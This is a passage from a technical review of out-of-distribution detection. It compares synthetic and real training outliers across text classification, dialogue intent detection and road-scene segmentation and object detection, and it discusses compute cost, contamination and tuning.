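Xu and colleagues gave their language models less information about the test. They held out classes from four datasets (questions, news articles, emotional tweets, and sentences that state a relation between two entities) and trained a classifier on the rest. GPT-3 received a list of the known classes and added new names to it. The researchers then deleted the names of the held-out classes from these additions, along with synonyms of the known ones. When "sadness" was held out, the list still contained "despair" and "disappointment". A smaller model, GPT-J, wrote 100,000 examples of the new classes, imitating the style of one example from each known class.

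A language model may accidentally write about a known class, so the researchers designed a more forgiving loss than OE. Write c(x) for the classifier's confidence. They added the average of

max(0, c(x_out) − c(x_in))

over pairs of outliers and ID examples to the ordinary classification loss. If the confidence is 0.8 on the outlier and 0.7 on the ID example, the penalty is 0.1. If the confidence on the outlier is 0.6, the penalty is zero, whereas OE would keep pushing the output towards equal probabilities.

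They trained with both losses on several sets of outliers and kept the BERT classifier and the maximum-softmax score the same, so the experiment comes close to changing only the source of the outliers. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four datasets.

| Training outliers | Contrastive loss | OE loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Wikipedia text | 74.1% | 74.6% |
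| Generated examples of new classes | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Real examples of the held-out classes | 88.0% | 96.7% |

The generated examples worked better than unrelated real text but much worse than real examples of the test classes. They produced about half as much gain as those real examples with the contrastive loss, but only about a fifth as much with OE. How well synthetic text replaces real text therefore depends strongly on the loss.

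Both real auxiliary sets are extreme choices. One is Wikipedia text, which looks nothing like a tweet or a short question, and the other contains examples of the held-out classes, which nobody has in advance. A fairer set might consist of tweets or news articles from another collection, with the known and held-out classes removed. Mukhoti and colleagues' image experiment also lacked a realistic set of real auxiliary data.

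In another variant, the researchers gave GPT-J the actual name of the held-out class. The average AUROC with the contrastive loss rose only from 79.4% to 80.6%, so failing to guess the right class was a small part of the generated text's weakness. Most of the remaining gap to 88.0% came from differences between the text GPT-J generated for that name and the real examples.

One problem is that many generated texts aren't novel. Xu and colleagues read 100 generated articles for each of four versions of the news task and found that 50.5% belonged to a known class and only 41% to a new one. OE was much more sensitive to this than the contrastive loss. On the dataset of questions, which had 2,800 training examples against 100,000 generated ones, OE with generated text cut classification accuracy from 96.6% to 71.3%. AUROC was 74.2%, compared with 76.6% for ordinary training and 85.0% for OE with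 Wikipedia text. On the other three datasets, generated text beat Wikipedia text by 2 to 7 points with OE.

BOOD's image experiments showed the same kind of damage, where outliers decoded from unmoved ID vectors reversed the detector. The problem is easier to measure in text, because people can read the outliers and count the mistakes. The amount of text seems less important than its quality, since 1,000 generated examples were enough to improve on ordinary training for all four datasets, by a measure that combines detection with classification accuracy.

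Xu and colleagues caution that kinds of outlier that a language model is unlikely to generate might still confuse the classifier. Their experiments don't test this, because all the held-out classes are ordinary topics, emotions, question types or relations.

### Mixed features and sentences from elsewhere

In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) reported results that did not simply favor real data. They studied dialogue systems, which sort requests by intent, such as checking a balance, and must detect requests that fit no known intent.

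Their synthetic outliers are mixtures of feature vectors. If h₁ and h₂ are BERT's vectors for two requests with different intents, the outlier is

θh₁ + (1 − θ)h₂

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. These points lie between the known classes, so the researchers expected them to be hard to distinguish from real requests. As easier outliers, they collected about half a million sentences from question-answering data and from reviews of businesses and films. The classifier has an extra class for unknown requests and trains on both kinds of outlier.

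Their ablation tests the two separately on CLINC150, which has 150 intents. The measure is F1 on the unknown class, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a detector catches 90% of unknown requests but only 60% of its alarms are correct, its F1 is 72%. The columns show how many of the intents the classifier knew. The methods in the last two rows use no outliers. One thresholds the maximum-softmax score, and the other applies a standard outlier detection algorithm to a trained classifier's features.

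| Method | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sentences | 36.9% | 28.8% | 48.3% |
| Feature mixtures | 87.8% | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| Both | 92.4% | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| No outliers, softmax score | 73.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| No outliers, outlier detection on features | 83.0% | 84.2% | 83.1% |

The mixtures did far better than the real sentences. By default, each training batch contained four times as many mixtures as real sentences, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers varied the two amounts separately, even a few dozen real sentences helped, but the gain stayed much smaller than with mixtures.

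This result is weaker evidence against real data in general than it seems. The real sentences gave a lower F1 than the softmax score on an ordinary classifier, probably because this detector flags a request only if the extra class has the highest probability, with no threshold to adjust. A network can separate film reviews from requests to a dialogue system by style and topic, yet still assign every new kind of request to a known intent. AUROC, which measures only the ranking, might have shown a smaller gap. The real sentences were also a poor match for the test, where the unknown inputs were other requests to a dialogue system.

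Using the mixtures alone was not clearly better than using no outliers either. It scored nearly five points higher than outlier detection on features when a quarter of the intents were known, less than one point higher when half were known, and almost three points lower when three quarters were known.

Combining the mixtures with real sentences gave the best score in every column. Adding the real sentences raised F1 by 4.6 to 5.9 points over the mixtures alone, even though those sentences were nearly useless on their own. The choice of real sentences made little difference to the combination, since replacing them with banking queries or questions from a programming forum changed overall accuracy by less than one point.

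Using too many mixtures could also lower accuracy. On a dataset of banking requests, accuracy fell sharply when Zhan and colleagues used 5,000 mixtures per batch instead of 400. They suggest that some mixtures land inside known classes, which would make this another case of outliers that aren't novel. A later intent detector, *DROID* (2025), also combines mixtures with real sentences. In trials with up to 16,000 mixtures and 4,000 real sentences, it performed most consistently with about 500 of each per pass through the training data.

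### An unknown object in a familiar scene

A foreign image is unusual as a whole, so one score is enough to reject it. An unknown object on a road may occupy a tiny part of an otherwise familiar image. A 40 by 40 pixel object covers less than 0.2% of a 720 by 1,280 pixel image. A vehicle also needs to know where the object is, since rejecting the whole view does not help it steer.

In road scenes, a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so each pixel of an unknown object gets a novelty score, even if the score is wrong. An object detector draws boxes around the things it recognizes and may draw none around an unfamiliar object. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that ordinary training makes this worse because it treats everything without a label as background, so the detector learns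 to ignore unlabelled objects.

Training outliers for these models therefore need a location as well as unusual content. For example, *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (2021) pastes patches of real photographs from another dataset at random places in driving images and labels their pixels as outliers.

Because unknown pixels are rare, AUROC also makes detectors look better than they are. Suppose 2,000 out of a million pixels belong to unknown objects. A detector that catches 90% of them and raises false alarms on 2% of ordinary pixels flags 1,800 unknown pixels and about 20,000 ordinary ones, so only 8% of its alarms are correct. Researchers therefore often report average precision (AP), which summarizes precision over all levels of recall.

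### Real and synthetic patches in segmentation

Researchers in this field call training outliers "negatives". Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* that real negatives can inflate test results, because the pasted objects may resemble the anomalies in the test set. Their method, NFlowJS, replaces real negatives with patches generated by a normalizing flow. The flow is trained to generate patches that resemble ID image regions and also bring the segmentation network's class probabilities close to uniform. Together, these two objectives should produce patches at the edge of the ID data.

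The survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) described NFlowJS as the best camera-based method of its time, citing three road-scene benchmarks. This shows that a method with synthetic outliers can be competitive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers, because the competing methods also differed in other ways.

Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2023) compare the two more directly in *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data*. They tested designs from *Hybrid Open-set Segmentation* (2023) on StreetHazards, a dataset of street scenes with anomalous objects, and used the same small segmentation network in every test. The real negatives were objects from ADE20K, a collection of labelled everyday scenes, and the synthetic ones were patches generated by a normalizing flow.

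In one design, the network has an extra output for the probability that a pixel is an outlier. The hybrid design also trains the network to estimate how likely each pixel is under the ID data. The researchers could use the outlier probability alone as the score, multiply it by the softmax uncertainty, or combine it with the estimated density.

| Design and score | AP, real | AP, synthetic | FPR95, real | FPR95, synthetic |
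|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output, outlier probability | 22.5% | 3.8% | 31.3% | 69.1% |
| Extra output, with softmax uncertainty | 22.5% | 8.9% | 19.1% | 24.0% |
| Extra output, with density | 24.6% | 12.1% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Hybrid, with softmax uncertainty | 17.1% | 14.4% | 21.9% | 23.0% |
| Hybrid, with density | 23.8% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 19.3% |

Real negatives outperformed synthetic ones on both measures in every comparison, but the gap varied widely. With the outlier probability alone, real negatives gave nearly six times the AP. In the hybrid design with the density score, FPR95 differed by only half a point, although AP still differed by seven points.

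The flow's training may explain part of this variation. In the rows for the extra output, the flow learned only to reproduce patches of ID images, so many of its "outliers" may have looked like ordinary pieces of street. In the hybrid rows, the losses on outliers also trained the flow. When Delić and colleagues blocked the training signal to the flow from the density loss but kept the one from the outlier output, AP with synthetic negatives fell from 16.7% to 15.6%.

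The two sources also differ in shape, since the real negatives are whole objects with natural outlines and the flow produces rectangular patches. A network trained on the patches could learn to look for straight edges, which would help little in finding an animal or a lost tyre. Cutting the real objects into rectangles, or the synthetic patches into object shapes, would show how much shape matters. The overlap that Grcić and colleagues warn about could also favour the real negatives, since ADE20K contains many kinds of everyday objects.

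The experiment is small and gives one figure per setting, without a margin of error. It includes no network trained without negatives, so it can't show how much the synthetic patches helped. Delić and colleagues think their network may have been too small for the hybrid design and recommend repeating the tests with larger models and more datasets.

*OpenGAN* (2021) also found an advantage for real outliers in street scenes. It used the Cityscapes dataset and treated pixels outside the known classes as novel. A classifier trained on such pixels from only 50 to 100 images beat the discriminator of a GAN trained without any. OpenGAN itself, which combines the real pixels with generated data, did best, as the combination did in the study of intents. The real outliers had a built-in advantage, however, because they came from the same leftover category as the test outliers.

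### Inpainted objects for a detector

Ilyas and colleagues made synthetic outliers that are complete objects in realistic surroundings. Their method, SynOE-OD, starts with a ChatGPT-generated list of 90 things that would be unusual in a street scene, mostly animals and household items. Stable Diffusion then paints one of these into a driving photograph, either in place of a known object such as a car or on a free stretch of road. The training set had 10,702 images from NuImages, a driving dataset, with about 82,000 known objects and 15,600 outliers. The detector learns the outliers as one additional class, so it has to find them as well as label them.

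The image generator doesn't always produce an object that matches the prompt, so the researchers checked its output with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. They tightened the box around each successful outlier, discarded the label when there was no object, and restored the original picture when the generator had produced another known object instead. The generator made this last mistake with 1,307 of the 9,952 cars the researchers tried to replace, producing another car each time.

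The checks were essential. Without the tighter boxes, AP on one test set was 1.3% instead of 46.9%. When the researchers left 2,741 outliers in the images without labels, AP on another set fell from 26.0% to 20.0%, because the training then taught the detector to ignore those objects. They conclude that the accuracy of the labels matters more than the number of outliers or what they depict.

The table compares three versions of SynOE-OD with the best earlier method on the OoDIS benchmark. The three versions trained on outliers in both NuImages and Cityscapes photographs. The earlier method gives text prompts to an open-vocabulary detector and does not train on outliers. AP here also depends on how closely the predicted boxes match the true ones.

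| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted detector, no outliers | 48.5% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with ResNet-50 | 48.8% | 26.9% | 35.3% |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with Swin-L | 57.6% | 25.7% | 35.9% |
| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO | 55.6% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

All three versions beat the earlier method on every test set, though one won by only 0.3 points on RoadObstacle. Grounding DINO already had much of this ability before it was trained on outliers. In a separate test with NuImages alone, its AP rose from 48.3% to 54.3% on RoadObstacle and from 26.4% to 29.2% on LostAndFound, a set of small road hazards.

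Ilyas and colleagues also trained VOS on the same driving images. It found only 16 of the 557 unknown objects in RoadObstacle, while SynOE-OD found 474. An ordinary detector found 142 when the researchers counted all its boxes as possible unknown objects. The VOS outliers are feature vectors for boxes that the detector has already drawn, so it learns from them how to classify a box but not where to draw one. This limitation of feature-space outliers doesn't arise in image classification, where the model doesn't have to locate an object before classifying it.

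The experiment most relevant to unforeseen objects removes concepts from the list. ChatGPT produced the list without reference to the test sets, but 20 of its 90 entries appear in them. The researchers removed those 20 and retrained. As a control, they removed 20 others that appear in none of the test sets. The table gives AP for the ResNet-50 version.

| Categories in training | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
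|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| Without the 20 in the tests | 47.2% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| Without 20 others | 48.3% | 25.9% | 31.5% |

Removing the test categories lowered AP by at most 1.5 points, a small drop compared with the gain from training on outliers. Across three training runs, AP varied by about 0.1 points on RoadObstacle and 1.2 on LostAndFound, so only the drop on RoadObstacle clearly exceeds chance variation. Grounding DINO's AP on LostAndFound fell more, by 3.6 points, but removing irrelevant categories instead lowered it slightly further, by 4.1 points. The researchers attribute the drops mainly to reduced diversity, which also mattered in image classification.

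This is good evidence that a model trained on inpainted outliers learns more than a list of named objects, although some of the held-out objects were similar to ones used in training. Eleven of the 20 removed categories were animals, and about 50 other animals stayed in the list. The other nine were road debris, such as tyres, cardboard and pylons, and the list had fewer similar objects to replace them. That may be why the RoadObstacle score, which depends on debris, showed the clearest drop.

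The detectors also needed few outliers. The researchers restored the original scene in some of the images, keeping the total number of images fixed. The columns show the share of outlier images they kept, and the last row gives AP on known objects.

| Test | None | A quarter | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 12.0% | 46.4% | 48.2% | 48.7% |
| RoadAnomaly | 2.4% | 26.1% | 26.2% | 26.0% |
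| LostAndFound | 5.2% | 29.9% | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Known objects | 40.4% | 40.0% | 39.9% | 38.7% |

Using a quarter of the outlier images gave 94% of the full set's gain on RoadObstacle, 91% on LostAndFound and all of it on RoadAnomaly. It also avoided most of the loss on known objects. With the full set, scores fell most for rare classes, by 3.5 points for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers, partly because inpainting had replaced many of their training examples.

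None of these tests includes a detector trained on real outliers. The obvious comparison would be a detector trained on scenes with real objects of the same 90 kinds pasted into the same places, with equally accurate boxes. A difference in performance would show whether the inpainted objects lack something real ones have or gain from blending into the scene.

### No comparison in service

All of these text and road-scene studies test on public datasets and none measures a deployed detector, so they can't show whether synthetic or real outliers work better in practice. The reward-model experiment concerns a practical task, but Abbas and colleagues don't report the results of training a language model with the filter in place.

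Road benchmarks also contain far more unknown objects than ordinary driving does. On RoadAnomaly, whose images come from the web, the version of SynOE-OD trained only on NuImages found 419 unknown objects and raised 1,222 false alarms, so about a quarter of its alarms were correct. On a normal commute, where most frames contain nothing unusual, that share would probably be much lower. A source of outliers that improves AP on a benchmark could be the worse choice for a driver if it causes more false alarms on empty roads. A manufacturer could test this by running two detectors that differ only in their training outliers on the same recorded drives. People would then need to review the alarms from both and a random sample of the frames that neither flagged.

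## Cost, and the real data that generators depend on

Papers that propose synthetic outliers usually begin by saying that real ones are expensive to collect. Liao and colleagues write that preparing real outliers by hand takes a lot of labour and time, and that some outliers just beyond the known classes are impossible to photograph. The amount of labour depends mainly on how clean the collection has to be.

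### What a set of photographs costs

For everyday images, collecting the data is the easy part. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 photographs were nearly enough, and at CIFAR size these fill only about 150 megabytes. The exact source may not matter much. For a classifier of film reviews, replacing Wikipedia articles with books from Project Gutenberg changed the average AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%. But the format has to suit the classifier. The resolution of 80 Million Tiny Images, for example, was too low for the Tiny ImageNet and scene classifiers.

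Removing overlap takes more work, and benchmarks need more of it than practical use does. According to *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021), the cleaning of 300K Random Images removed pictures of CIFAR classes, pictures of classes in two scene collections, and pictures with divisive metadata. Any developer has to remove the known classes. Removing the scenes only keeps the training outliers separate from common test sets. A developer outside research would have no reason to do it, because a detector that may be given scenes should train on them.

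A collection can also become unusable. In 2020, the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images took it offline. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that it contained racist and sexist labels and pornographic images. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), the owners blamed an automated process that had taken its search terms from a database of English nouns. They said the collection was too large, and its images too small, for manual inspection to guarantee the removal of everything offensive, and they asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

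The withdrawal made later comparisons harder. Bitterwolf and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no established replacement for the withdrawn images in CIFAR experiments. They used OpenImages for their own training, but for several older methods they had to rely on networks that other teams had trained on the withdrawn images.

Other papers, including *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), switched to 300K Random Images. This dataset is a cleaned subset containing less than half a percent of the withdrawn collection, so using it is in tension with the owners' request. It still works well as a source of outliers. In that paper, OE reached an AUROC of 98.6% on CIFAR-10 and 89.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.3% and 80.2% for ATOL, which synthesizes its outliers.

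Synthetic outliers would be most valuable for images such as medical scans or sonar, which, unlike everyday photographs, may have no large collection of related images to download. But Liao and colleagues warn that BOOD may work less well on data very different from the images its generator was trained on. Text-to-image models are therefore likely to be weakest in some of the fields that most lack real outliers. Methods that make outliers from the ID data alone don't have this limitation, which may be one reason synthetic defects work well in factory inspection.

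A company also has to check that its licence allows it to train on the photographs. Legal questions remain if it uses a generator, because the generator has its own terms of use and its own training images.

### How long synthesis takes

In *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, Gao, He and Pu (2024) report computing times for several methods on CIFAR-100. Their own method, OAL, takes outliers from inside Stable Diffusion before the model turns them into images. They ran their experiments on one V100 graphics processor but took the Dream-OOD times from the paper that introduced it, so those times may come from different hardware. Liao and colleagues give times for both Dream-OOD and BOOD.

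| Method | Hours before final training | Hours of final training | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier (Gao and colleagues) | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| VOS (Gao and colleagues) | 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| OAL (Gao and colleagues) | 0.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Dream-OOD (quoted by Gao and colleagues) | 18.3 | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| Dream-OOD (Liao and colleagues) | 8.2 | 8.5 | 16.7 |
| BOOD (Liao and colleagues) | 8.2 | 8.5 | 16.7 |

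The two totals for Dream-OOD differ by ten hours, mostly because learning the text-aligned feature space took 8.2 hours in one account and 0.6 in the other. A difference of a few hours between papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is faster than another.

Feature-space sampling can be slow, even though it produces no images. Training with VOS took more than five times as long as ordinary training. VOS has to draw new vectors throughout training because the feature space keeps changing, and it can't reuse them for another network.

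Generating 100,000 images took 7.5 hours by one account and 10.1 hours by the other, or 0.27 and 0.36 seconds per image. These are elapsed times, so the total computing time depends on how many processors ran at once. Eight processors running for 7.5 hours would use 60 processor-hours.

### A comparison for 100,000 outliers

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier and can download a suitable photograph collection in negligible time. Assume that training takes as long with photographs as with BOOD's images, that VOS takes as long as it did on the other team's hardware, and that a person needs two seconds to decide whether an image shows a known class.

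| | Photographs | VOS vectors | BOOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing before training | None | None | 8.2 hours |
| One training run | 8.5 hours | 12.6 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Total for one run | 8.5 hours | 12.6 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Total for ten runs | 85 hours | 126 hours | 93 hours |
| Time for a person to check every outlier | 56 hours | Not possible | 56 hours |

VOS generates outlier vectors throughout training instead of producing a fixed set. If it keeps one vector per class at each step, with 100 classes and 128 images per step, it still exceeds 100,000 vectors within three passes through the training data.

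Generating images doubles the compute for a single run but adds only about 10% over ten runs, because the images can be reused. At ten runs, VOS uses the most compute of the three. Generated images need checking as much as photographs do, and checking either kind takes far longer than generation. Looking at a random sample of 1,000 takes about half an hour and estimates the share that show known classes to within about three percentage points, but it doesn't remove the known-class images outside the sample.

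Training on outliers can also reduce classification accuracy, sometimes substantially. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* reports a CIFAR-100 accuracy of 75.0% for OE but 62.1% for the energy-based loss, using the same photographs. For synthetic methods, Liao and colleagues report accuracies of 70.1% with GAN samples and between 78.0% and 78.9% with VOS, Dream-OOD and BOOD, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary classifier.

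### What "data-free" leaves out

Yoon and colleagues write that SONA beats methods that use real outliers "without requiring any additional datasets". Users don't have to collect more data, but SONA relies on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on an enormous number of web images. The table ranks methods by how much outside data went into their outliers, from least to most.

| Outside data | Examples |
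|---|---|
| None | VOS, ASCOOD, a GAN trained only on ID images |
| A pretrained image or image-text encoder | NPOS with CLIP, the GAN by Mukhoti and colleagues |
| A text-to-image model trained on web images | Dream-OOD, BOOD |
| A text-to-image model and a list of outside classes | SONA in its main experiment |
| Collected photographs | OE |

Only the methods in the first row are strictly data-free, and their results vary. In an object-detection test with PASCAL VOC as the ID data, VOS reached an AUROC of 88.7% without any collected outliers, only 1.5 points below the 90.2% for OE with photographs from OpenImages. But on the image classification benchmarks, VOS was mostly no better than the energy score on a network trained without outliers.

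A pretrained encoder can contribute more to novelty detection than the outliers made with it. OAL trains its classifier both to imitate a large pretrained image model and on 300 synthetic outliers. Gao and colleagues separate the effects of the imitation and the outliers in an ablation.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9% |
| Outliers without imitation | 80.1% |
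| Imitation without outliers | 83.5% |
| Both, average of three runs | 83.4% |

The best of the three runs that combined the pretrained model with the outliers reached 84.9%, but on average the outliers added nothing. The pretrained model seems to account for the whole improvement, so OAL's short computing time is weak evidence that synthetic outliers can help with little computation.

### Replacing a collection or searching one

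A text-to-image model could be just an indirect way to search its training images, and asking it for a photograph of an airliner would then be much like looking one up on the web. In that case, methods like SONA would still depend on real auxiliary data and would only save the user from storing it.

SONA's prompts allow a partial test. The main experiment used 800 outside class names. Yoon and colleagues also tried prompts from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and two subsets of those names, one of classes close to the ID classes and one of classes far from them.

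| Source of the prompts | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LAION | 87.33% | 94.65% |
| Close ImageNet classes | 88.38% | 94.60% |
| Far ImageNet classes | 87.31% | 94.47% |
| Random choice from the 800 classes | 88.38% | 95.87% |

Without the curated list of classes, SONA lost about one point in each group. With LAION prompts, it kept 82% of its gain over the energy score on near novelty and 76% on far novelty, and still beat OE by 2.5 and 5.6 points. The list therefore helps but is not essential. SONA scored almost the same with LAION prompts as with the far ImageNet classes, which suggests that LAION prompts did worse on near novelty because few of them described things similar to the ID classes.

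This ablation changes only the prompts, and Stable Diffusion was still trained on LAION images. It therefore shows that SONA doesn't need the ImageNet list, but not that it could work without web data.

Other results show that generating pictures of outside classes isn't enough. Images generated from the plain names of outside classes helped as outliers on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-100 they gave a lower AUROC than the 89.5% that Liao and colleagues report for the energy score without outliers. SONA also gained almost nothing when its guidance applied to the whole picture, even with the same generator and class names. Its success depends on placing a new object in an existing ID photograph, which no image search could do.

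A text-to-image model can replace the user's photograph collection, but it still depends on the real images it was trained on. It can also combine what it learned into images that no collection contains. To measure how much that matters, researchers could give the same prompts to Stable Diffusion and to a search engine over LAION, then train one detector on the generated images and another on the retrieved ones. If they then applied SONA's editing to both sets of images, pasting the retrieved objects into in-distribution photographs, any remaining difference between the detectors would come from the generator.

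Overlap with the test set is harder to control with a generator than with real outliers. Benchmarks require that real training outliers share no classes with the test outliers, but the web images used to train Stable Diffusion almost certainly include many of the test classes. Restricting prompts to a list of permitted class names limits this problem, since the detector is trained on the generator's output and not on those web images. Dream-OOD and BOOD generate images from altered vectors that have no name, so the images could show a test class by chance, and researchers would have to inspect them to find out.

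### Real outliers used for tuning

A method can train only on synthetic outliers and still use real ones to choose its settings. The clearest example is the early GAN detector by Lee and colleagues, who tuned it on samples from each test set. Those samples are more informative than any auxiliary collection because they come from the same data the detector is tested on. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the GAN samples without that tuning, they got only a small gain.

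Newer methods also have many settings. Liao and colleagues tried six values for BOOD's extra steps, four for the share of vectors selected and five for the maximum number of steps. That makes 120 possible combinations, not counting the step size or the weight of the outlier loss. They set that weight to 2.5 for CIFAR-100 and 1.0 for ImageNet-100. Comparing settings by AUROC or FPR95 requires novel images, so a developer with none would have to keep the published values and hope they suit the new task.

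Tuning a synthesizer can take many real outliers. Suppose a detector accepts 40% of novel images with one setting and 38% with another. For that difference to be twice its standard error, a developer would need a separate set of about 4,800 novel images for each setting. Testing both settings on the same images would reduce the number, but it could easily remain in the hundreds or more. Liznerski and colleagues needed only about 256 random photographs as training outliers to beat the best method that used none. A developer who has enough real outliers to tune a synthesizer may therefore have enough to train on directly.

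Random or synthetic validation outliers avoid this problem, but can lead to settings that suit the wrong kind of novelty. SONA has an advantage here because its scores changed little across the four values that Yoon and colleagues tried for each of its two main settings.

### Outliers that show known classes

Synthetic and real outlier sets can both contain examples of known classes. The generated news articles and the inpainted road objects had this problem. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that collections from the web often include known classes too, and that cleaning them by hand is expensive.

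The density-ratio argument shows when this does harm. Suppose that a share c of the training outliers are really ordinary ID examples, and that p_out(x) is the density of the genuine outliers. With equal numbers of ID examples and training outliers, the ideal classifier's odds that x is an outlier become

(1 − c) × p_out(x) / p_in(x) + c

These odds still rise with p_out(x)/p_in(x), so the ranking of inputs doesn't change, and neither do AUROC and FPR95. Contamination therefore doesn't hurt an ideal learner if it contains each kind of ID example in proportion to how common that kind is in the ID data.

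Contamination concentrated in one class, however, can make even an ideal classifier flag that class as novel. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and trucks make up 20% of the training outliers. Trucks are only 10% of the ID data, so any truck is at least twice as likely to come from the outliers, and the ideal classifier flags every truck as novel. Generators may well fail in this uneven way, since some objects are harder to replace than others. Developers should therefore measure contamination for each known class, not just overall. Evenly spread contamination may also harm real networks, because they have limited data and the wrong labels add noise.

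Peng and colleagues clean a mixed collection automatically. They train a classifier for a while on the labelled ID images, then use the energies of those images to set two thresholds. Images in the collection with energy below the lower threshold join the known classes, those above the upper threshold become training outliers, and the method discards the rest. Earlier methods used clustering to divide the whole collection into ID images and outliers, so they had to assign even the uncertain images to one group or the other.

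This saves human labour, but the classifier sorts its own training data. If it is confidently wrong about a novel image, the image has low energy and may be added to a known class, even though training on such outliers would help the classifier most. Filtering may also do harm when the collection is already clean. UDG, one of the clustering methods, trained on photographs of the 800 outside classes in the ImageNet-200 benchmark. Its classification accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary classifier, perhaps because it added some of those photographs to the known classes.

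### Using both sources

Real and synthetic outliers can complement each other, and the costs above are a reason to use both. A developer could start with a few tens of thousands of photographs and generate images only for the kinds of novelty missing from them. Peng and colleagues describe a group of methods that instead synthesize more informative outliers from collected ones.

Combining the two sources gives mixed results. Combinations did best in the study of dialogue systems and in OpenGAN's street scenes. But MixOE, which blends ID images with real outliers, did worse than plain OE on ImageNet-200, where both methods used photographs of the same 800 classes as outliers. MixOE's AUROC was 82.6% on near novelty and 88.3% on far novelty, compared with 84.8% and 89.0% for OE.
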